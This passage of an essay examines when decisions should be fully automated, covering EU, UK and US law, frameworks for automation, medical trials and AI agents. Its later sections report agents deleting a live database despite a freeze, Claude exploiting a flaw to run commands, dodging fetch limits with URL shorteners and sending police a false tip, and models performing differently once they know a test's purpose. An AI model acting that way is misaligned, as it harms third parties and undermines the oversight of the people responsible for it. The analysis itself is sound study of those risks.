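If the agency has confused the applicant with someone who has unpaid debts, the American notice may be the quickest way to find out, since it might give payment history as a reason even though the applicant has always paid on time. If the file is correct but the applicant missed the payments while in hospital, a list of reasons won't help, and the applicant needs the right under European or British law to explain this to a person.

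If the lender has an employee click "refuse" after the software has done so, the same rules still apply in the EU and the UK, because the employee has no real influence. If the employee did weigh each application, Article 22 and the British safeguards would no longer apply to the lender's decision. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive and the American duty to give reasons still would.

### Legal tests compared with low consequences and validation

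The first legal question, whether a decision has a significant effect, resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition that unacceptable results have no significant consequences. But Article 22 applies to correct decisions too. A lender whose software never made a mistake would still need an exception to use it without human involvement.

Article 22 also deals with decisions about one person at a time, so it is poorly suited to harm that builds up across many people. Missing one job advertisement may affect a person too little for Article 22 to apply. The pattern that Ali and colleagues found on Facebook falls under discrimination law, or under the AI Act's rules on targeted job advertisements once they apply.

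Validation has no comparable role in these rules. Under the preamble to the GDPR, operators should use sound statistical methods and reduce the risk of errors, and the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. In both, accuracy is an additional duty, and meeting it doesn't release the operator from the others. Software that is right about 99% of 100,000 applicants is wrong about 1,000, and the overall accuracy figure doesn't help any of them discover or correct the mistake.

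This is a convincing reason to let people challenge a decision, but a weaker reason to insist that a human make it. At its top two levels, Canada's directive has no exemption for software that has proved more accurate than the officials. Reviewers often overturn correct outputs, so the rule could increase errors in the most serious cases.

Some legal permissions do depend on proven accuracy. Regulation B lets American lenders use an applicant's age as a factor in a scoring system if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound", which includes validating it initially and periodically by accepted statistical methods. Even then, the system may not count old age against an applicant, and the lender must still give reasons for a refusal. Aviation authorities approve the design of collision avoidance equipment based on tests and simulations, and the rules then require pilots to follow the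 equipment's instructions.

German speed cameras may come closest to letting validation replace an explanation in a decision against an individual. If the device is of an approved type and the police used it as instructed, a court can accept its reading, less a set tolerance, without having an expert examine it. The driver has to point to specific evidence of a fault, much as a defendant does under English law's presumption that computers work. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that drivers can in principle ask for measurement data that isn't in the case file, to look for a fault themselves.

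## Choosing which decisions to automate fully

The law often lets the operator choose whether to automate a decision fully. A British lender, for example, is allowed to let software refuse loans, but still has to decide whether it should. Two proposals from July 2026 offer criteria for this choice, one for individual actions and one for whole jobs. Neither has results from real decisions yet.

### Five properties of an action

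Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, deals with software security, where AI models now write programs, defend them and attack them to look for flaws. How far to automate an action depends on five properties:

- Consequence: how much harm a wrong action does.
- Reversibility: whether someone can undo it, and how fast.
- Time-criticality: whether the action has to come sooner than a competent person could review it.
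- Verifiability: whether anyone can check the result by means independent of the system that acted.
- Adversarial exposure: whether an attacker can influence the inputs.

Ghanem gives reversibility the most weight, because an error that someone can undo wastes only time or money. In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The data survived because there was a stored copy.

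Under these criteria, a machine may act without supervision only if the action does little harm, is easy to undo, has an independent check and gives attackers little opportunity. Removing duplicate security alerts qualifies. An action that can't wait for a person may still go ahead if it is reversible or checkable, but someone has to set limits beforehand and be able to stop it. For example, a machine may block a suspicious sender if the block expires automatically. If an error would be grave or permanent and there is time, a person approves each action. Only people may change the limits or what the system is supposed to do.

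Verifiability is the hardest property to judge. A second AI model is a poor check if it tends to miss the errors that the first one makes. If the two share no other cause of failure within a given situation, then

share of outputs with an undetected flaw = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the checker misses errors in the same situations that lead the first model to make them. Suppose a model writes a flaw into 10% of its programs, and the checker misses 20% of flaws that someone else planted. If the two failed independently, 2% of programs would have an undetected flaw. If the checker misses 60% of the first model's own flaws, the rate is 6%. Ghanem divides the actual rate by the rate expected under independence, which gives 3 here. A ratio of 1 would mean that the checker is independent.

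Buying the two models from different companies doesn't guarantee a ratio near 1, since both may have learned from the same public code. Ghanem cites experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, who combined five AI-written versions of a program by majority vote. This gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed. Conventional tools that check for memory errors don't share the models' training, but they can find only the kinds of flaw their designers defined.

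The article reports no experiment of its own and leaves each organisation to set the thresholds for "high" and "low". Ghanem also warns that physical systems need separate treatment. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, nobody can undo a collision, and there is no time for a person to approve a manoeuvre. One passage of the article allows machines to act that quickly only if their actions are reversible, which would rule out automatic collision avoidance. The scoring rule is more lenient and accepts an independent check in place of reversibility. That rule seems right for aircraft, where extensive simulation and flight records have to make up for the inability to correct a fatal error.

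### Five gates for a job

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, start from what an organisation loses when software takes over a job. They work at Santander AI Lab, a research group at the Spanish bank. A job has to pass these gates in order:

1. Automation brings a net benefit of at least 15%. If not, keep the person.
2. The organisation won't lose expertise that nobody can write down. If it will, keep the person.
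3. It can still cope when the software fails. If not, keep the person.
4. Regulators are unlikely to require human oversight. If they are likely to, let the AI act under a person's supervision.
5. Customers and staff won't lose a relationship they value. If they will, let a person decide with the AI's help.

Each of the last four gates produces a risk score from 0 to 1, and the job fails at 0.70. The score for regulation combines the effect on customers, the demands of regulators and the cost of bringing people back. For a British loan officer, the calculation is

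0.4 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.913 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.85

The job fails this gate, so the AI would decide on loans while a person supervised. But the example assumes that the rules require human oversight, whereas British law now lets most lenders automate the decision with safeguards. Without that assumption, the score for regulators' demands, the middle term, could fall below 0.55, and the job would then pass.

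None of the protocol's 40 inputs covers how often the AI or the person makes mistakes. An organisation can choose to include the monetary value of better quality at the first gate, but this is optional. A cheap but inaccurate system could therefore pass, so the gates can supplement error measurement but not replace it.

The protocol's most useful feature is that it counts small risks together. A job that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes every gate, but the final check sends it for human supervision because the limit for the weighted average is stricter, at 0.60. The protocol also warns when fully automated tasks make up at least 80% of the working time in a process. It drops this warning if regulation requires a person at any one step. That exception is weak because the person may not know how to do the other steps during an outage.

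Rodríguez Arias and colleagues applied the protocol to four simplified office jobs. It recommended automating invoice entry but keeping people to sort incoming incidents and review software architecture. For coaching managers, it recommended that AI only assist. The weights and thresholds came from discussions within the lab. An ongoing comparison with past automation decisions had not yet produced results, and nobody had tested whether two analysts would give the same job the same scores.

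### Eight decisions compared

The following table applies both sets of criteria. Its entries are judgements, and an operator with better checks or more vulnerable customers could reasonably change them.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can someone undo it? | Time for a person? | Independent check | Open to manipulation? | Cost of removing people | Automate fully? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing an advertisement | Tiny for shoes, larger for jobs | No | No | Audit of who saw it | Yes | Very little | Yes, for ordinary goods |
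| Sorting a letter | Usually small | Yes, with a delay | Yes, for a few letters | Address directory | Rarely | Practice with hard addresses | Yes, except doubtful letters |
| Flying a collision avoidance manoeuvre | Many deaths | No | No | Simulations and flight records | Rarely | Pilots' practice | Yes, if the pilot can take over |
| Paying a tax refund | Moderate | Often, but not from a thief | Yes | Employers' and banks' records | Yes | Skill at spotting fraud | Yes, if the records match |
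| Refusing a loan | Often serious | Partly | Yes | None for most refusals | Yes | Attention to unusual cases | Only with reasons and a real appeal |
| Renewing a prescription | From trivial to fatal | Not after the patient takes the drug | Usually | Medical records and tests | Yes | A chance to notice new symptoms | Yes, for stable patients on low-risk drugs |
| Imposing a prison sentence | Very serious | No | Yes | None | Yes | Mercy and public responsibility | No |
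| Buying something or sending a message as an AI agent | From trivial to ruinous | Purchases often, messages rarely | Usually | Depends on the task | Yes | Knowing what someone did in your name | Only within limits set beforehand |

Tax refunds are difficult to automate fully because thieves will reuse any kind of false return that gets through. A tax office can reduce the risk by automating only refunds below a set amount that go to a bank account the taxpayer has used before. It should also treat payments differently from demands for money, which the Robodebt scheme automated. A wrong demand can cost a household its rent, while an overpaid refund costs the public a little.

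With loans, wrong refusals are the errors that stay hidden, so one solution is to automate approvals and leave refusals to people. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, began trialling a similar approach in six states in January 2026. AI helps to decide whether to authorise certain treatments in advance, but only a clinician can refuse them.

Under this arrangement, a loan officer receives only the applications that the software would refuse, and so knows its verdict before opening the file. Ghanem argues that such a reviewer is no longer independent. The lender could mix in some applications that the software would approve, without telling the officer which they are. It could also lend to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay.

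### Trials in medicine

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI from a company called Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The list excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the AI issues renewals without review.

If the doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, the rule of three puts the error rate below 1.2%. A sample of that size is enough to detect a gross fault, but not a dangerous drug combination that occurs once in 10,000 renewals. Before the trial, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. But urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and the AI and the doctor can agree and both be wrong. The best reason to go ahead is that some patients stop taking their tablets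 when they can't get an appointment. The trial should also measure the risks of waiting for a doctor.

Another approach is to automate only the reports on healthy patients. In 2023 Louis Plesner and colleagues published a test of commercial software on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients in Danish hospitals. The software would have cleared 130 of them without a radiologist. Ten of the 130 X-rays were abnormal, one of them critically. But those ten were under 1% of all the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had missed more than a quarter. (The radiologists did much better on critical findings, catching 93.5%.)

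Plesner and colleagues tested the software on old X-rays, so no patient's care depended on it. The result supports automating the clearest cases, but automating only those would have saved little work, since radiologists would still have had to read more than nine in ten of the X-rays.

### When machines outperform their overseers

Some people would automate any decision where software gets better measured results than people do. This position takes the victims of errors seriously. If officials wrongly refuse more claims than software would, keeping the officials wrongs more people for the sake of a principle those people may not share.

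On this view, human oversight loses its point once the machine outperforms the overseer. For yes-or-no decisions, there is a simple proof that the more accurate party wins most disagreements. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, so

machine's accuracy − person's accuracy = share of cases where only the machine is right − share where only the person is right

If the left side is positive, the machine is right in more than half of the disagreements. A machine that is right 99% of the time and a person who is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would disagree in about 59 of 1,000 cases, and the machine would be right in about 50 of those. Letting the person prevail every time would lower accuracy from 99% to 95%.

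But the operator can also investigate a disagreement. Those 59 cases would include nine or ten of the machine's ten errors. If the operator can find out the right answers, an overseer less accurate than the machine is still very good at flagging its errors. The person becomes less useful for this as they make more of the same errors as the machine, so independence matters as much as accuracy. Replacing the person with another AI may not help, because in research by Goel and colleagues that Ghanem cites, different models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

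Ghanem argues that even when people no longer approve individual actions, they should still decide what the system is for, answer for what it does, and be able to stop it. Greater skill wouldn't entitle software to decide the purpose. It might predict better than any doctor how long each patient would live with a new kidney, but people should still decide whether younger patients come first. The power to stop the system matters most under attack, since someone who has corrupted a model may also have corrupted every automatic check that uses it. Ghanem accepts that the argument about answering for the system depends on present law, which holds people and organisations responsible for AI.

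### Rights, dignity and mercy

Others would reserve certain decisions for people, however well machines perform. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personal Data as a Human Right* that decisions affecting fundamental rights require human judgment and a chance to contest them. Their best argument is that a record captures what someone did at one moment, which may have been an exception or may no longer be true of them. Treating it as a fact about the person is a kind of disrespect, so people need a right to reply to what others infer about them.

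A right of reply requires a person to listen to the reply, but not to make the first decision. An official who reads only the file has the same partial record as the software. For someone who qualifies for a benefit, an automatic payment today may respect their dignity more than a human decision in four months. The dignity argument for having a person decide first is much stronger when a reply would come too late, as it would for someone who has already spent a week in a cell.

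Human discretion has a practical defence as well. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of a manager who buys raw materials for a company. A manager instructed to buy at a fixed price could not respond to a fall in the market, or to a rumour that the supplier treats its workers badly. The company gives the manager discretion for this reason, but that discretion is less valuable when the owners can calculate the best decision themselves. Fagan thinks companies keep discretion because circumstances change in ways nobody foresees. This is a good reason to keep people making these decisions for now, but it would weaken if machines handled surprises better.

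The argument for mercy doesn't depend on skill in the same way. A judge who shows mercy imposes less than the rules call for, perhaps because of a circumstance they don't mention. If programmers listed every such circumstance, the offender would be entitled to a shorter sentence rather than shown mercy, though the offender might not mind the difference. In 2019 Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offered a deeper reason to keep human judges. They argued that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment, and software can't stand trial or go to prison.

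But when judges have discretion, similar offenders get different sentences. American federal judges generally had to sentence within set ranges until the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005. In 2014 Crystal Yang, a legal scholar, found that sentencing differences between judges had doubled since the change. An offender may therefore spend extra months in prison because of which judge got the case.

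That is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that a machine would choose the right sentence. Nothing that happens later can show how long a sentence should have been. Researchers can count how many people reoffend, but a sentence is also supposed to punish, deter others and be in proportion to the crime, and people disagree about how much each of these matters. Without an agreed measure, nobody can show that the machine does better than the judge. A formula could still set the maximum sentence and leave the judge free to go lower. This would allow mercy and limit how harsh a judge could be, though some offenders would still be luckier than others.

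### AI agents and the two original conditions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing its own steps, such as searching the web, running code or filling in forms. General-purpose agents fit poorly with both of Doshi-Velez and Kim's conditions for omitting explanations. Whether an error has significant consequences depends on the task, and the same agent can compare hotel prices or pay the deposit. Validation is also hard because there is no fixed problem to study. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, point out that agents act in situations their designers never listed, and that their rarer actions may include using tools unsafely and disclosing private data. An agent might complete 3,000 errands without a mistake, but that result applies only to similar errands, and the next user may want something else.

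Test results may also be a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its score substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered it substantially. This is a problem for validation because a model that guesses the purpose correctly could do better in a test than in real use.

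Anthropic has found such problems in its own agents. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions on what it could read. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), Claude was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it sent the police a false tip.

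Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. They are still useful evidence that agents can make kinds of mistakes that simpler machines can't. A sorting machine can put a letter in the wrong bin, but it can't contact the police. The report gives examples rather than an error rate, so it doesn't show how often agents do such things. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use.

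### How much autonomy users grant

Many users already let agents act without approval. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions. The share rose to more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experience may have given them good reason to trust it, or they may have tired of the interruptions.

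Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some evidence that users were tired of reviewing permission requests. They approved 97% of the agent's requests to act but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. They seem to pay attention when a decision is worth considering and to approve the rest with little thought. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for several kinds of subscription. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and allows the rest.

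Before the change, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check missed only six of the commands that the testers stopped, so using both would have stopped 943.

In the published figures, the testers and the check missed the same 110 commands. If their errors had been independent, they would both have missed about 100. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check also caught but only 5% of those it missed, which made them less useful as a backup to the check.

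The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks harmless ones. Still, the difference is too large for a little more care to close. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits Ghanem's prediction that auditing a sample of actions catches more errors than asking a person to approve each one when there are many actions, but the experiment didn't include such audits.

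An automatic check also has to withstand attackers. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with the check switched on. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate of such attacks. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, and if each scenario counts as one trial, the bound rises to about 4%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

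### Whether to refuse fully autonomous agents

In 2025 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code without limits set by people. Such systems have far more freedom than those that only act without approval for each step. Mitchell and her colleagues argued that risks grow as people give up more control, and saw no benefit from full autonomy that would justify those risks. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other evidence and found it was false.

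The best argument for full automation is that some work goes better without people. Ghanem describes a 2025 competition, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, that banned human help. The AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and 18 previously unknown real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task. But they worked within the bounds of a competition, and its organisers could check the results. This is good evidence for letting agents act alone within limits, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to remove those limits.

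Limits work only if they hold when the agent tries to get around them. In some of Anthropic's cases, Claude used URL shorteners to avoid restrictions on its page-fetching tool. Luo and Leon-Garcia therefore propose enforcing limits outside the agent, in the software that connects it to its tools. They have built a prototype of some of the main parts.

A bank could enforce a limit on an agent's purchases. The card needs a daily limit as well as a cap on each purchase, because 1,000 purchases of €50 would cost €50,000. The user could also restrict the card to shops that give refunds. Messages are harder to limit because the recipient may act on one before anybody notices a mistake. An agent could send routine messages, such as confirming a dentist's appointment, to people the user has approved, after a delay in which the user can cancel them. The agent should not send a message that makes an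 accusation, accepts a contract or goes to a stranger until the user has read it.
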